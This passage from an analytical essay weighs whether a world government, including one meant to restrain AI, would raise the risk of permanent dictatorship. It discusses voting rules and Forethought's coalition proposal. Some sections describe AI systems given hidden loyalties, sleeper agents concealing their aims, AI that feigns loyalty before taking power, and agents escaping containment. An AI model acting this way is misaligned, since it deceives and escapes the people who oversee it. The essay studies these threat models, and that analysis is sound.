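| 1% | 0.5% | 52% | 67% | 67% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 61% | 91% | 91% |
| 1% | 0 | 63% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
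| 0.1% | 0 | 10% | 39% | 100% |

Over a century, the risk of failure matters most, so a government with a 0.1% risk and no chance of recovery does better than one with a 1% risk and a good chance of recovery. Over many centuries, the second does better, because the first could never recover from even a single failure.

#### Ten separate states

Suppose the world has ten states, each of which is a dictatorship a third of the time, independently of the others. All ten will be dictatorships at once only (1/3)¹⁰ of the time, or about 1/59,000. Suppose also that recovery becomes impossible once all ten have fallen. If they all start as democracies, with the same yearly chances of falling (1%) and recovering (2%) as before, they will take more than 300,000 years on average to reach that point, compared with 100 years for a world government with a 1% yearly risk.

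But the ten states have as much dictatorship on average as a single world government with the same *p* and *r*. About a third of them are dictatorships at any given time, and at least one is a dictatorship 98% of the time. The world government would be a dictatorship a third of the time. Dividing the world makes it very unlikely that everyone will be unfree at once, but it reduces the average amount of dictatorship only if free states make failure rarer or recovery easier elsewhere.

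These results depend heavily on the assumptions:

- **The states are independent.** Real countries influence one another. Fascism spread across Europe between the world wars, and communist governments fell together in 1989. If just one year in a thousand brought a shock that turned all ten states into dictatorships, they would all be unfree at least 1 time in 1,000, nearly 60 times as often as in the simple calculation.
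- **The yearly risk stays the same.** A democracy may become more secure as it gets older. If the risk began at 1% and then fell by a twentieth every year, the total risk over all future time would be only about 18%, even with no chance of recovery.
- **A world dictatorship never recovers.** This assumption makes the long-run figure 100%, and it is the hardest to test, because there has never been a world government.

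### Would recovery be impossible?

Caplan quotes Orwell's list of four ways a ruling group can fall: outsiders conquer it, the masses revolt, a strong and discontented middle group arises, or the rulers lose confidence in themselves. A world government would by definition rule out only foreign conquest. If Caplan is right about foreign examples, its rulers would also be less likely to lose confidence, but a dictator could still face rebellion, quarrels among officials or a successor with different ideas.

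Some rulers have given up power without foreign military pressure. In 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, suspended civil liberties and jailed her opponents. She called an election in 1977 and lost it. Indians could still compare their government with democracies abroad, so the case does not prove that democracy would recover without them.

Old empires are a slightly closer comparison for a world government, which would have no outsiders. Koenig-Archibugi (2011), in *Is global democracy possible?*, quotes Hedley Bull's remark that a single government has often ruled much of what its subjects took to be the known world. None of these governments was permanent. The Qin dynasty united China in 221 BC, ruled it harshly, and fell to rebellions about 15 years later. A world dictatorship could also break up. Caplan himself thinks secession would be a serious danger to a world of totalitarian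 states, because a new country might liberalise and make the rest look bad.

All this makes it unlikely that *r* would be exactly zero, at least with the technology of the past, but modern surveillance could make revolt and secession much harder. The argument against world government also doesn't require *r* to be zero. If *r* were 0.1% a year, a dictatorship would last 1,000 years on average, which is effectively permanent for anyone born under it.

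### Can the whole world stay democratic?

Koenig-Archibugi has done the most to test the claim that a world democracy would fail. In 2011 he looked for conditions that a country must meet to become democratic and that the world as a whole does not meet. He considered conditions such as a small population, a shared culture, wealth and low inequality. He concluded that only some degree of political centralisation was necessary, so global democracy might be unlikely but was not impossible.

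His 2024 book went further and estimated how long a world democracy would last. He used a machine-learning method called lasso, which sifts through many variables and keeps those that best predict an outcome. The work had two stages:

1. He gave the program data on the geography, economy, culture and society of most of the world's countries over 120 years, and it learned which features predicted how long democracy would survive.
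2. He then entered the figures for the whole world as if it were one country, with all its inequality and its many languages and religions.

Democracy Without Borders' *A democratic global polity is more feasible and desirable than many think* reports that this imaginary country had a "rather high" chance of staying democratic, about the same as the average for countries that had been democratic at some time since 1900.

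Koenig-Archibugi's evidence is a good answer to Somin's claim that the world is too poor and inexperienced for democracy to last. It comes from the record of most of the world's countries, while Somin offered a comparison with Germany in 1933. It also answers Rawls better than he answered the advocates of world government in his time.

It is a much weaker answer to Caplan. Every country in the data had neighbours, so no statistical model fitted to the data can show how a democracy behaves without them. Democracy Without Borders' *Book review*, a friendly critique, similarly calls the evidence from individual countries imperfect but valuable. The model also predicts only how long democracy survives, not how long a dictatorship would last afterwards, so it is evidence about *p*, while Caplan's argument is mainly about *r*.

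The average is not very reassuring either, because it includes countries such as Germany, whose first democracy lasted 14 years. Germany became a democracy again after other countries defeated it. If a world government became a dictatorship, there would be no other countries to defeat it, so it would need to do better than average.

### A state that nobody proposes

Advocates also object that critics have the wrong kind of world government in mind. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out that virtually all proposals for world government are federal. Rawls, by contrast, defined a world government as a unified regime with the powers that central governments normally have. The philosopher Debra Satz called the choice between today's sovereign states and an all-powerful world state a false dilemma, because there are many arrangements in between.

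Goodin's point is a strong reply to Rawls and a partial one to Arendt. *The Universal Republic* describes a world state that would share its powers of law-making, taxation and force with national governments. If those governments kept their own police and courts, a would-be dictator would have to overcome nearly 200 governments. People could also compare how different countries were run, and some could move, so the federation would keep part of the protection that separate states now provide. *New Thinking on an Old Dream*, which supports a limited world government, accepts that the fear of global tyranny is the main objection and relies on such decentralisation to reduce the danger.

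However, the same feature makes a federation less able to control AI. If Country A kept an army strong enough to resist a world dictator, it could also use that army to defend a forbidden data centre. A federation strong enough to close the data centre against Country A's wishes would be more dangerous if a dictator took it over. Designers can look for ways to ease this conflict, but they can't assume that making a world government federal removes it.

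Caplan and Somin both doubt that limited powers would stay limited. Caplan gives the example of a global environmental agency. Environmental rules affect most of the economy, so an agency strong enough to enforce them would end up deciding much of what national governments now decide, and might grow into a political union. An agency for AI could grow the same way, because businesses in every industry use AI.

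### Compared with what?

Sovereign states also have a poor record. Caplan cites estimates that the Soviet, Nazi and Maoist regimes killed about 110 million civilians in total, while the world was divided into many countries. Rival states removed Hitler, but only after the worst war in history, and another war between great powers could be nuclear. The philosopher Charles Jones accepts that a world government might be tyrannical, but says this does not show "the status quo is preferable". He adds that states themselves often violate their citizens' rights.

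These facts show that the present system is unsafe, but not that a world government would be safer. Most of these harms have ended, whereas people fear that the harms of a world government never would. The comparison changes if the present system could also produce a permanent disaster.

Nick Bostrom, one of the editors of Caplan's book, suggested one such disaster to him. A country that achieved a breakthrough in AI or another technology might use it to subjugate the rest, so a democratic world government could protect against global totalitarianism better than the status quo does. Caplan replied that no country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough, and that any world government would have to begin democratically.

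Caplan concedes that if only drastic measures could save humanity from extinction, a slight risk of totalitarianism would be "the lesser evil". Suppose a world government would reduce the probability of extinction by *E* and raise the probability of permanent dictatorship by *T*, and that such a dictatorship would be *k* times as bad as extinction. Considering only these two risks, a world government is worth having if *E* is greater than *k* × *T*.

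Caplan's estimates put *T* at about 25 percentage points. If permanent dictatorship is as bad as extinction, so that *k* is 1, a world government would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 25 points. Someone who puts that risk at 10% should therefore reject a world government, even if it would remove the risk completely. Someone who puts the risk at 50%, and thinks a world government would remove most of it, should accept. A federation that added only 5 points to the risk of dictatorship would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 5 points. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, in which case the required reductions would be larger.

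Much of the disagreement may therefore be about AI rather than government. When Caplan reviewed the dangers covered in *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008, AI did not worry him, and only nuclear war made him hesitate. With so little to gain from a world government, almost any risk of permanent dictatorship would have been too great for him to accept.

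## Does advanced AI make global dictatorship likelier with a world government or without one?

Advanced AI would make any dictatorship harder to remove. It could also give one company or government power over everyone else, even if nobody planned a world government. A world authority that stopped the race to superintelligence would reduce this second danger, but anyone who captured the authority could rule for a very long time. Under some plausible estimates, a world government makes dictatorship more likely but lowers the overall risk of disaster.

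### How AI could replace the people a ruler depends on

A dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse to obey. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the Oxford research group Forethought, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check, because a leader could replace people with AI systems loyal to one person.

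In one of the report's scenarios, an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state insists that they obey their commander-in-chief. The makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots later carry out some illegal orders. The head of an AI company could also tell its AI workers to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation would build it into the next, until systems with that loyalty controlled weapons. Researchers have already made AI "sleeper agents" that hide their aims until they can act on them.

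Strikes and uprisings would also lose their force. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that if machines did all the economic and military work, people would have no labour to withhold. People could lose this leverage without a coup. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), states have always had some interest in preserving themselves, but their dependence on human populations has restrained them. A state that drew its wealth and strength from AI could treat its citizens as a nuisance.

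Surveillance used to need many people too. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 staff and roughly twice as many informers, in a country of 16 million. AI could search everyone's messages and movements for signs of dissent at a small fraction of the cost. 80,000 Hours adds that reliable lie detection would help a regime find conspirators.

Succession may matter most. Caplan thought the Soviet and Maoist systems ended because new leaders didn't want to carry on. A dictator could avoid this by putting an AI in charge of the army and police, with orders to pursue the same aims for ever. The AI could keep many copies of itself and use error correction to repair any copy that changed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also argues that a dictator could guarantee the permanent loyalty of AI supporters much more easily than that of human ones.

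*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Secret police can't frighten an AI agent into confessing, and a regime whose machines put people out of work will have more disaffected citizens. The first point is good as long as alignment remains unsolved. OpenAI could not contain its own agents in 2026, and a dictator might do no better. But this is little comfort to everyone else, because an AI that escaped a dictator's control would be outside human control. Forethought's coup report describes a plotter who seizes power using AI systems that only pretend to be loyal and later take power themselves. The second point is weaker, since disaffected citizens are less of a threat to a regime that no longer needs them.

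### How likely is a permanent dictatorship?

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, breaks the danger into three steps. A totalitarian regime has to emerge, dominate all or much of the world, and entrench itself indefinitely. Its rough estimate for the next century multiplies three slightly different probabilities:

- a 25% chance that technology makes permanent entrenchment possible
- a 25% chance that, if so, someone tries it
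- a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds

The result is about 0.3%. If that risk stayed the same for ten centuries, it would add up to about 3%, not far from Caplan's 5% for the next thousand years.

The last of the three numbers, the chance of success, does the most to keep the overall estimate low. 80,000 Hours put it at only 5% partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. If the chance were 50%, the overall risk would be ten times as high. A dictator who had captured a world government would face no resistance from other states, so 5% is probably too low for that case. But we can't use the estimate to judge whether a world government would be safer, because it covers several routes to dictatorship. In some, a regime with superior AI conquers or intimidates everyone else. In another, countries peacefully give more power to international institutions, which totalitarians then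 take over.

80,000 Hours originally ranked stable totalitarianism below the world's most urgent problems. Its later profile ranks extreme concentration of power among them. This is a broader danger, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions, whether or not they rule cruelly.

### A world government that nobody planned

People who oppose a world government usually assume that the alternative is a world of separate states. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) questions this. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at nearly all intellectual work, and suggests that the first project to build it could become a world government in practice:

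1. The project has to decide whose wishes the AGI will follow when its written rules are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board.
2. The AGI takes over AI research and quickly improves itself into a superintelligence, a process known as an intelligence explosion.
3. The project gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. It might build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and stop rivals from developing superintelligence.
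4. Other countries keep only as much power as the project chooses to leave them.

Forethought describes this as work in progress and does not claim that it will happen. Whether it does depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and whether the project can manage without outsiders such as chip makers.

The risk of dictatorship also depends on who runs the AI project. A private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government can watch it and take it over. If a government ran the project, other countries could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips until they got access to the AI. A coalition of governments would be harder to stop, especially if it included the whole chip supply chain. A coalition might therefore be more likely to become a world government, but less likely to become a dictatorship, since the other members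 could oppose any member that turned authoritarian. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies for this reason, with weighted votes and a temporary charter.

The 2026 essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* is more pessimistic. Suppose that DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The superintelligence would defeat any troops the president sent to the data centres, and DARPA could refuse an order from Congress to hand over control. According to the essay, it makes little difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds ASI first, because democracy would then survive only "by the grace of whoever controls ASI".

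The essay allows that global dictatorship might be avoided in two ways. AI might improve slowly, with control of it widely spread, so that no new system could overpower all the copies of the previous one. Or the superintelligence might protect democracy and refuse orders to violate people's rights. The second would require an AI whose protection of democracy and rights nobody could later change, so a mistake in how it was designed to protect them would be permanent.

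The winner of an AI race would also have a motive to stop every other AI programme, which is what people want a world authority to do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes that a state with a decisive advantage could do this by threats or military force. The race might thus end in a worldwide ban on superintelligence, enforced by a government that most of the world never voted for.

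#### How fast and how concentrated?

Both arguments depend on one project getting far ahead, and a short lead is decisive only if AI improves very quickly. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 19% more capable than the rival's (2^(3/12)). If capability doubles every month, it is eight times as capable (2³).

So far, rivals have tended to catch up. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post about a powerful Anthropic model, describes the history of AI as one of "rapid diffusion" and expects other companies to match the model's hacking abilities before long. This diffusion makes a single world ruler less likely, though the post adds that it also lets smaller groups disrupt a country at a critical moment. 80,000 Hours gives other reasons why power might stay spread out. Automating AI research might speed it up only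 slightly, and people who have power today, including voters, will try to keep it. A plotter might be afraid to rely on an AI that could turn against its owner.

One reader of the essay objected that DARPA would probably hand control to the government, which would in any case step in before the project became so powerful, and that Oppenheimer did not take over the United States. But Oppenheimer could not have used the bomb without the army, whereas the essay is about a weapon that could replace an army. The US government is a better comparison. For four years it was the only government with atomic bombs, and it didn't try to rule the world, although some Americans wanted to use force to keep the Soviet Union from getting them. This is some evidence that a leading country may hold back. However, the United States had only a few bombs at first, and it couldn't have governed other countries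 with bombs alone.

Even if the government stepped in, that would only change who held the power. The same reader, who is not American, worried that more than 95% of humanity would have no say in what happened next.

Others expected several superintelligences to police one another. This is the most hopeful possibility for people who want neither a race winner nor a world government. It works only if no system gets too far ahead of the others and the systems don't cooperate against humans.

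### Would stopping AI require a police state?

The opposite fear is that a world authority created to restrain AI would itself become the tyranny. Matthew Barnett (2023) set out this argument in detail in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He defined an indefinite pause as legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date, and he put the chance of one at 10% to 50%. A short pause could turn into a long one, as happened after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to abandon it. And because nobody knows how to prove that an AI is safe, a government that demanded proof might never lift its ban.

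Barnett doubts that separate states could keep such a ban going. They can't even get rid of tax havens, and a country that broke a ban on AI would gain far more than a tax haven does. A lasting pause would therefore probably need a world government, which might have to go to war with countries that refused to join.

The government would also have to become more intrusive as AI became cheaper to build. Barnett estimated that it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a ban made chips 11 times as expensive, this trend would bring prices back to their original level in seven to ten years. Better methods reduce the cost even faster. One estimate found that the computing needed for a given result in computer vision halved about every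 nine months. If both trends continued, with computing prices halving every two and a half years, a training run that cost $1 million would cost about $6 ten years later.

At that price, the authority would have to watch ordinary computers as well as large data centres, and suppress research that people can now publish freely. Barnett quotes a hypothetical scenario from Bostrom, who was not proposing it, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones and officers check anything suspicious. Barnett also fears that the habits of a police state would outlast the ban, just as communist rule still affects how eastern Germans vote.

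He makes an exception if an AI catastrophe is clearly imminent, because he thinks even a global police state would be better than the catastrophe. In 2023 he didn't think the evidence came close to showing that one was. He complained that the arguments for catastrophe had little to do with how real AI systems behaved, and that GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. This complaint is harder to make now that real agents have broken out of their containers and attacked other organisations, though these incidents don't show that a catastrophe is imminent.

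#### Replies to Barnett

One reader replied that people and governments would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted total surveillance. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, where they can't vote for their leaders. That shows how common dictatorship is, but not that free countries would agree to one. The reader's argument is less reassuring once a world authority exists, because an authority with its own police could add surveillance gradually.

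Heninger, who has studied technologies that societies chose not to pursue, replied in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) with examples of technologies that were restrained without a global police state. American regulation made new nuclear power plants so expensive that companies nearly stopped building them for decades. Opposition from scientists and activists has held back even research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. China arrested the researcher who genetically modified human embryos. Heninger argues that innovation depends on a few places that are hard to recreate elsewhere, so strict rules in the leading countries can stop a technology almost everywhere.

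This weakens the calculation that ends at $6, which assumes a ban would not slow the trends it was meant to stop. Heninger expects progress in AI methods to slow dramatically once money and talent go elsewhere. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and they would have less reason to improve them if they lost most of their customers.

The treaty banning biological weapons is a less encouraging precedent, because the Soviet Union signed it and kept making the weapons. The Soviet programme could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, according to *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025). A country also has much more to gain from superintelligence than from cheaper reactors, so it would have a stronger reason to cheat.

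Heninger's evidence mostly concerns pauses of about 50 years. Barnett has accepted that ordinary regulation might hold AI back for that long, but not for 1,000 years. Heninger doubts that a police state would last 1,000 years either, because each generation would have to persuade the next that it was worth keeping. Every past government has depended on such persuasion, but one that used AI to replace its human supporters might not.

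The length of the ban is therefore crucial. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?* argues that a ban need not be very invasive today, because building the most advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. It adds that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. Both points are fair, but the first weakens if AI gets cheaper to build. A 20-year ban, used to work out how to align AI, would need much less policing than one meant to last centuries.

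#### A ban or a monopoly?

If a world authority enforced a ban on superintelligence for everyone, including itself, a ruler who took over the authority would still need human soldiers and officials. The ruler could do without them if the authority had its own superintelligence or a public laboratory capable of building one. Guerreschi's plan includes such a laboratory to persuade countries to join, but the laboratory would also make a takeover more dangerous.

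Forethought's coup report advises governments to avoid a single central AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) raises a similar concern about safety measures that reduce competition or give only a few people access to advanced AI. It accepts restrictions but argues that they should address specific, measurable risks. A ban on training runs above a certain size would meet that standard better than a world monopoly, although someone would still have to enforce it.

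### Comparing the risks

Jebari and Adler argue that a world authority would reduce the danger. In their view, great powers take reckless risks with new weapons, such as AI, because they fear one another. A "world system of governance", which could be anything from a close union of states to a single world state, would end that competition. They also expect it to be stable and count this as an advantage, but it is one only if the system has a good constitution. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that with no rival states and with AI to entrench it, a global government's constitution could last an extremely long time.

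A simple model can compare the two dangers. Without a world authority, let *W* be the chance that the winner of the race seizes permanent power, and *L* the chance that humans lose control of AI. With one, let *D* be the chance that the authority becomes a permanent dictatorship, and *F* the chance that it stays democratic but fails to stop the race, given that it doesn't become a dictatorship. The total risk is then:

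- without an authority: *W* + *L*
- with an authority: *D* + (1 − *D*) × *F* × (*W* + *L*)

All the estimates in the table are invented. The first row is a starting case, and each of the others changes one number.

| Invented estimates | Dictatorship, without authority | Dictatorship, with authority | Either disaster, without authority | Either disaster, with authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *W* 5%, *L* 10%, *D* 10%, *F* 20% | 5% | 11% | 15% | 13% |
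| A winner is more likely to seize power (*W* 20%) | 20% | 14% | 30% | 15% |
| Losing control of AI is unlikely (*L* 2%) | 5% | 11% | 7% | 11% |
| The authority is better protected (*D* 3%) | 5% | 4% | 15% | 6% |
| The authority is weak (*F* 80%) | 5% | 14% | 15% | 21% |

In the starting case, a world authority doubles the risk of dictatorship but slightly reduces the total risk of disaster, because it makes humans less likely to lose control of AI. Someone who thinks losing control would be as bad as dictatorship should therefore accept the authority, but someone who cares only about dictatorship should reject it.

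That second conclusion is sensitive to the estimates. If we change one estimate at a time, the authority stops being the safer choice when *L* falls below about 7%, *D* rises above about 12%, or *F* rises above about 37%. The authority would reduce the risk of dictatorship, considered on its own, only if *D* were below about 4%.

The writers discussed above would fill in the table very differently. *By Strong Default* implies a very high *W*, so almost any authority that really prevented superintelligence would look worthwhile. 80,000 Hours' rough estimate implies a *W* of well under 1%, so a world authority could hardly reduce the risk of dictatorship, and the case for one would rest on *L*. With Caplan's 25% as *D* and the same 20% for *F*, an authority would be worthwhile only if the combined risk from the race were above 29%.

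*D* and *F* are also connected. Giving the authority more inspectors and weapons might cut *F* from 20% to 5% but raise *D* from 10% to 20%. The total risk would then be about 21%, higher than with no authority. Weakening the authority so that *D* fell to 3% and *F* rose to 80% would leave the risk at nearly 15%, about the same as with no authority. Advocates therefore need safeguards that make the authority harder to capture without making it much less able to stop a forbidden project.

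The model also leaves out the danger of creating the authority. Forethought warns that countries excluded from a project that might come to rule the world would have reasons to steal its AI, neglect safety to catch up, or attack it. Countries that expected a world authority to be hostile might react the same way.

Even a small yearly risk of dictatorship adds up, so a short-lived authority would be much safer, provided it gave up its powers on time. But Germany's three-month moratorium shows how easily a temporary measure can become permanent.

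## How would votes be shared among unequal and undemocratic countries?

No voting rule can fully satisfy powerful, populous and small countries at once. If votes follow population, India and China have more than a third of them. If every country has one vote, the smallest states, with less than 1% of the world's people between them, can block a two-thirds majority. Both rules give the United States a share of votes well below its actual power, and it could refuse to join. A world parliament would also seat delegates from dictatorships, unless it admitted only democracies and left out China.

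Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 74% of the world's people live in the autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. The figures come from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which relies on thousands of experts to grade countries. A country that holds elections can still count as an autocracy if they are not free and fair enough. India's classification as an autocracy matters most, because the country has nearly 18% of the world's people. If India counted as a democracy, the share living in autocracies would be about 56%.

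### Counting people, countries or square roots

The table applies three voting rules to the UN's 193 members, with 2026 figures from Worldometer's *Population by country*.

| Country | Population (millions) | One person, one vote | One country, one vote | Square root of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,477 | 17.8% | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| China | 1,413 | 17.0% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| United States | 349 | 4.2% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
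| Iceland | 0.4 | 0.005% | 0.5% | 0.08% |

The last column is the square root of each country's population in millions, which is about 18.7 for the United States, divided by the sum of all 193 square roots, about 832. Under one country, one vote, an Icelander has roughly 3,700 times the voting weight of an Indian. Square-root weighting reduces that to about 60 times.

Weighting each country's vote by the square root of its population can give people in large and small countries equal influence. The British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed this in 1946 for an assembly in which each country's delegation votes as a bloc. One person's vote changes the national result only if everyone else is evenly split. If each person voted by coin toss, the chance of a tie among *N* voters would be about √(2/(π*N*)), or 1 in 1,250 for a million voters and 1 in 12,500 for 100 million. A voter in the larger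 country is therefore a tenth as likely to decide their country's vote. Because the larger country has 100 times as many voters, the square root rule gives its bloc ten times the weight, which makes the two voters' influence equal.

Real voters often read the same newspapers and support the same parties, so their votes aren't independent. The statistician Andrew Gelman and colleagues concluded from actual elections that voting weights should rise almost in proportion to population. Penrose's argument also fails if delegates from the same country vote individually, as campaigners for a world parliament want.

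Those campaigners prefer a looser rule. UNPA Campaign's *How many seats would go to country X, Y, Z?* recommends "degressive proportionality", under which larger countries get more seats but fewer per person, as in the European Parliament. In the models it cites, China gets 3% to 10% of the seats and India gets 2.8% to 9%. UNPA Campaign's *A democratic world parliament is possible, study concludes* (2009) describes a Berlin think tank's comparison of four such models.

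All these rules leave the United States with a small share. The geographer Joseph Schwartzberg tried to correct this by averaging a country's shares of world population, UN budget contributions and UN membership. An older calculation put the United States first with about 9% of the votes, ahead of China with under 8%. China now pays about 20% of the UN's regular budget, against 22% for the United States, so it would have about 12.5% of the votes and the United States still about 9%. A leading state therefore has reason to distrust even a formula that favours it, because the same formula may later favour a rival.

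### Two chambers

Many advocates would combine equal votes for states with representation by population. According to UNPA Campaign's *How democratic is the General Assembly of the United Nations?*, Václav Havel, then the Czech president, told the UN in 2000 that it should have one assembly of equal states and another elected by the world's people, with seats roughly in proportion to population. The two assemblies would make global law together. *A World Parliament* (Leinen and Bummel, 2024) also outlines a legislature with two chambers.

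If a decision needs a majority in both chambers, a group of countries can block it by controlling enough votes in either one. The table assumes that each country's delegates vote together.

| Majority needed in both chambers | Can block in the chamber of people | Can block in the chamber of countries |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | The 7 most populous countries (51% of people) | The 97 least populous countries (3.4% of people) |
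| Two-thirds | India and China (34.8% of people) | The 65 least populous countries (0.9% of people) |

A law would have to pass two chambers, one where every country has an equal vote and one where votes are weighted by population. If only the first existed, states with about 8% of the world's people could pass a law by a two-thirds majority. Seven governments could outvote the other 186 if votes depended on population alone. Requiring both chambers to agree prevents these outcomes, but it also lets either the most populous countries or the very small states block a decision, so fewer decisions pass.

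Whether a deadlock between the two chambers is dangerous for AI depends on what the law permits in the meantime. Suppose Country A wants to build a data centre for a forbidden kind of AI. If the law allows every project until both chambers vote to stop it, Country A needs support in only one chamber to go ahead. If the law forbids every large project until both chambers license it, a deadlock blocks the data centre. The second rule makes deadlock safe, but it also lets a minority hold up useful projects indefinitely.

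### The veto

The United States could not block anything alone in either chamber, unlike in the UN Security Council, where it is one of the five countries with a veto.

A world government that kept the veto could not act against the five countries that hold it, or against any country they chose to protect. The United States and China lead in AI, so the authority could not act in the cases that matter most. But if it removed the veto, it would lose the support of those countries. Under a two-thirds rule in the chamber of people, where votes follow population, the United States would need partners with another 29% of the world's population to block a decision, and China would need another 16%. Britain, France and Russia each have less than 2% of the world's people and would lose nearly all their power to block. India would gain the most, since it has no veto now.

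The five permanent members of the Security Council can refuse this trade by blocking the necessary amendment to the UN Charter, as UNPA Campaign's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges. Other countries could write a new treaty without these five, but it would not bind them. In 1946, Baruch asked for much less, proposing to lift the veto only for violations of atomic rules, and the Soviet Union still refused.

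Designers could weaken the veto without abolishing it. One option is to require two great powers to object before a decision fails. No power could then block decisions alone, but an American president would have to find a partner among governments that might all want to slow America down. Another option, which resembles Baruch's clause, is to remove a country's veto when it is accused of breaking the rules. The authority could then condemn the United States or China, but this wouldn't force either to comply. It would be hard to persuade Washington to accept either change, and if it rejected the plan, most of the leading AI companies would be outside the rules.

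### A coalition of democracies

Forethought proposes that a coalition of democracies run the first project to build AGI, which it thinks might turn into a world government. The coalition would use fixed, weighted votes and would not include every country at the start.

The details are in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which calls its own specifics almost certainly wrong. There would be nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which help supply the chip industry. Votes would follow shares in the project:

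- the United States would hold 52%
- the eight other founders would hold 15% between them
- all countries that obeyed the project's rules would divide 10%
- later members could buy the remaining 23%, including companies, which would get no votes

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of the votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what aims to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block them but not pass them alone. The nine founders would have 67% of the votes between them, just enough to pass a major decision.

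The second condition matters because if companies bought all of the 23% and their shares dropped out of the count, the American share of the votes would rise to 68% (52 / 77). Only the need for six of the nine founders to agree would then restrain the United States.

#### The reasons for it

Forethought proposes giving the United States 52% of the votes mainly for the sake of feasibility. A global democracy would require the United States to give up a lot of power, so demanding one might lead it to build AGI alone, and control by one country is the outcome Forethought most wants to avoid. Trump's "totally rejects" remark at the UN in September 2026 suggests that this fear is realistic, though he might well reject the coalition too.

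A more controversial reason is that including everyone might add little. Forethought wants people with many different moral views to share control, because some of them are then likely to be thoughtful. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number sharing control by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. But the number of people is a poor measure of how varied their views are. The nine founding countries are mostly rich and Western, so adding India, Nigeria and Brazil would bring in more disagreement than adding the same number of Europeans.

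Votes would be fixed because AGI might make populations grow very fast. If a digital mind counted as a citizen, a country could create voters by copying them. Suppose a country with 1% of the world's voters doubled its number every year while the number elsewhere stayed the same. After seven years it would have 128 voters for every 99 elsewhere, a majority of 56%. Fixed votes remove the incentive to do this. But, as Forethought concedes, they would also leave a country badly underrepresented if its human population grew or its digital citizens deserved a say. The United States could use its 52% of the vote to block any amendment that reduced its share, so it matters whether the arrangement ends on time. The draft treaty would replace it within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that came first.

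Votes would be weighted because giving each country one vote would heavily favour small states. Forethought says around 100 of them would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The number is 63 among UN members, all with fewer than about 3.5 million people, and reaches 100 only if territories such as Guam count as countries.

#### Where the survey figures come from

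Forethought also argues that a global democracy might be more likely to turn authoritarian. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by a strong leader or by the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* lists 22 of the countries in a footnote but doesn't name the survey. They match the countries in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), except that Pew also includes the United States and Australia. Pew surveyed about 31,000 adults in early 2023 and counted everyone who approved of military rule, or of a strong leader who could make decisions without interference from parliament or the courts.

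The 64% doesn't appear in Pew's article, which reports a median of 31% across all 24 countries and national figures from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. The 64% is probably an average weighted by population. India has about 42% of the people in the 24 countries, so it would contribute about 35 of the 64 points, and the other 23 countries would average about 49%.

The median for all 24 countries equals Forethought's figure for the likely members. The fair comparison depends on the voting rule. In a parliament with one person, one vote, Indians would have influence in proportion to their numbers, so 64% is the relevant figure. With one country, one vote, the typical country matters more, and most of the contrast disappears.

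The answers are also weak evidence about how people would vote. When Pew asked an open question about what would improve democracy, no more than 1% in any country suggested replacing it with something undemocratic. Many people in the likely member countries also like strong leaders. The Independent reported figures of 32% in the United States and 37% in Britain, which is above the median.

### The case for including everyone

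The nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's people. If every country obeyed the rules, India would receive roughly 1% of the shares with nearly 18% of the world's population, while the United States would have 52% with 4%. Forethought itself calls the membership "unrepresentative and unjust" to most of the world and defends it only as the best that may be feasible. If people should have a say in decisions that could kill them, so should people outside those nine countries. The choice of founders is also odd because support for a world government is lower in free countries, so the coalition would start with the publics that like the idea least.

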